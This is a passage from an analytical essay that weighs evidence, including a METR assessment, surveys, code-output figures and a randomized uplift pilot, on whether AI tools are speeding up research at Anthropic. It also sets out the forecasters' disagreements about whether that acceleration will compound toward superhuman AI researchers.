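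Most other evidence suggests smaller speed-ups than the Slack polls. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR expected the speed-up to overstate the gain in value, and gave reasons to doubt the size of both figures. METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because earlier research showed that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

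Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, so his estimate is too high if AI writes more lines to do the same job.

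METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that did not rely on self-reports. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

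A gain of 1.8 between two models released four months apart is striking, but AI does best on tasks like this one, which have a clear measure of success. The pilot doesn't show how much faster people become at choosing which experiments to run, or how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Before METR's assessment, Greenblatt had thought such large effects improbable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if it had.

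### Whether the speed-up will compound

A speed-up can last without growing. If progress stays at twice the old pace, three years bring six years' worth. If the pace doubles every year, from two to four to eight times the old pace, three years bring fourteen years' worth. If it returns to normal after one year, they bring four. METR's assessment covers roughly the first of those years, so it fits all three cases equally well.

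The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made a large revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (If progress is 90% faster and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made it 72% faster.) Less than three months earlier, in even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

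Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By this the group means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. All six authors now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates:

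| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-ups that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

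The method in the first row gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. The forecast therefore depends less on compounding than the "intelligence explosion" argument might suggest. It depends on the new pace lasting another year and on the group being right about how much AI has to improve.

The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data. If those sources overstate the recent acceleration, most of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

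Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see the evidence for that conclusion. Lorica considers the central finding significant despite its limitations.

Naam reached the opposite conclusion in September, before METR published. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. For example, if each doubling of AI ability made the next one twice as hard, AI would have to double the speed of research each time to keep the pace constant. With a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, measured in doublings, it would raise that speed by only 7% to 15%. Each doubling of ability would then take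 nearly twice as long as the last unless companies also added more people and computing power.

On this view, AI can speed up research for a while without causing an explosion, because growing budgets drive most of the progress. METR's estimate of AI's contribution, if correct, is evidence that the feedback is stronger than Naam thought, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Showing that would also require knowing how quickly new ideas are becoming harder to find, and Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress that would help measure this.

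Arvind Narayanan has observed that companies release software only moderately faster even when AI writes essentially all their code, which raises a related doubt. Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit the overall gain. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)).

The same arithmetic allows for a late surge. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by a factor of 12, the whole job goes 5.7 times as fast. If it speeds up the remaining 10% by the same factor, the whole job goes 12 times as fast. Slow overall progress while AI automates the easier tasks is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow once AI can do the harder ones.

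Tadepalli also argues that if better unreleased models gave a company a growing advantage in research, the leaders should pull further ahead. Yet Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, caught up on public benchmarks with its latest Gemini models, though he accepts that it may still be behind on unreleased models. He also stresses that METR's assessment concerns research on AI itself. Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near expect AI to struggle in other fields, where data are harder to collect, and METR's findings at Anthropic don't show whether they are right.

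### The biases each side alleges

The critics allege that people are overreacting and making a persistence error. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes people who felt physically ill after reading METR's assessment. If forecasters move their dates sharply after alarming news but hardly at all after reassuring news, they are making a predictable mistake.

A series of revisions in one direction doesn't prove this, because the news may have all pointed that way. The AI Futures Project also has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo had earlier concluded that progress in 2025 was slower than in their scenario. Tadepalli himself first endorsed METR's findings, then moved back towards doubt within weeks.

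How far a forecaster should have moved depends on how much she trusts METR's estimate. Suppose she had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 and had given a 4% chance to 1.7 or more, with her uncertainty bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and METR's figures then implied 1.7. Her new best guess should be about 1.4 if she thinks such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, or about 1.6 if she thinks they are typically wrong by a factor of only 1.1. She should move all the way to 1.7 only if the estimate is almost exact, which METR doesn't claim. But forecasters may also have had other reasons to move, and Lifland and colleagues say they did.

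Those who revised their views sharply, or thought others should have done so sooner, say people underreacted. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising, since the companies had been warning of such acceleration. He says that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's assessment came out. He thinks people who needed to revise their views sharply in November had made a mistake earlier.

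The mistake Cotra describes is closer to a compounding error. She thinks "twice as fast" sounds less dramatic than it is, because people don't work out how much faster the researchers must be or what would follow if each improvement sped up the next. That could explain why some readers were unimpressed by the figure, but not why Naam or Tadepalli disagree with her. Both use explicit models of growth, and they disagree with her about which numbers to put in.

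People who expected fast AI progress have the better forecasting record. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that in 2022 superforecasters put a 2.3% chance on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he argues that the best objections are about how fast and how far AI will go, not about the direction of change.

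However, past underestimates can't show who is overreacting to METR's assessment. Those forecasts were mostly about what AI would be able to do by a given date, while this dispute is about why progress sped up and whether it will keep speeding up. Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark result so far and still reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic's next year will look like the last one.
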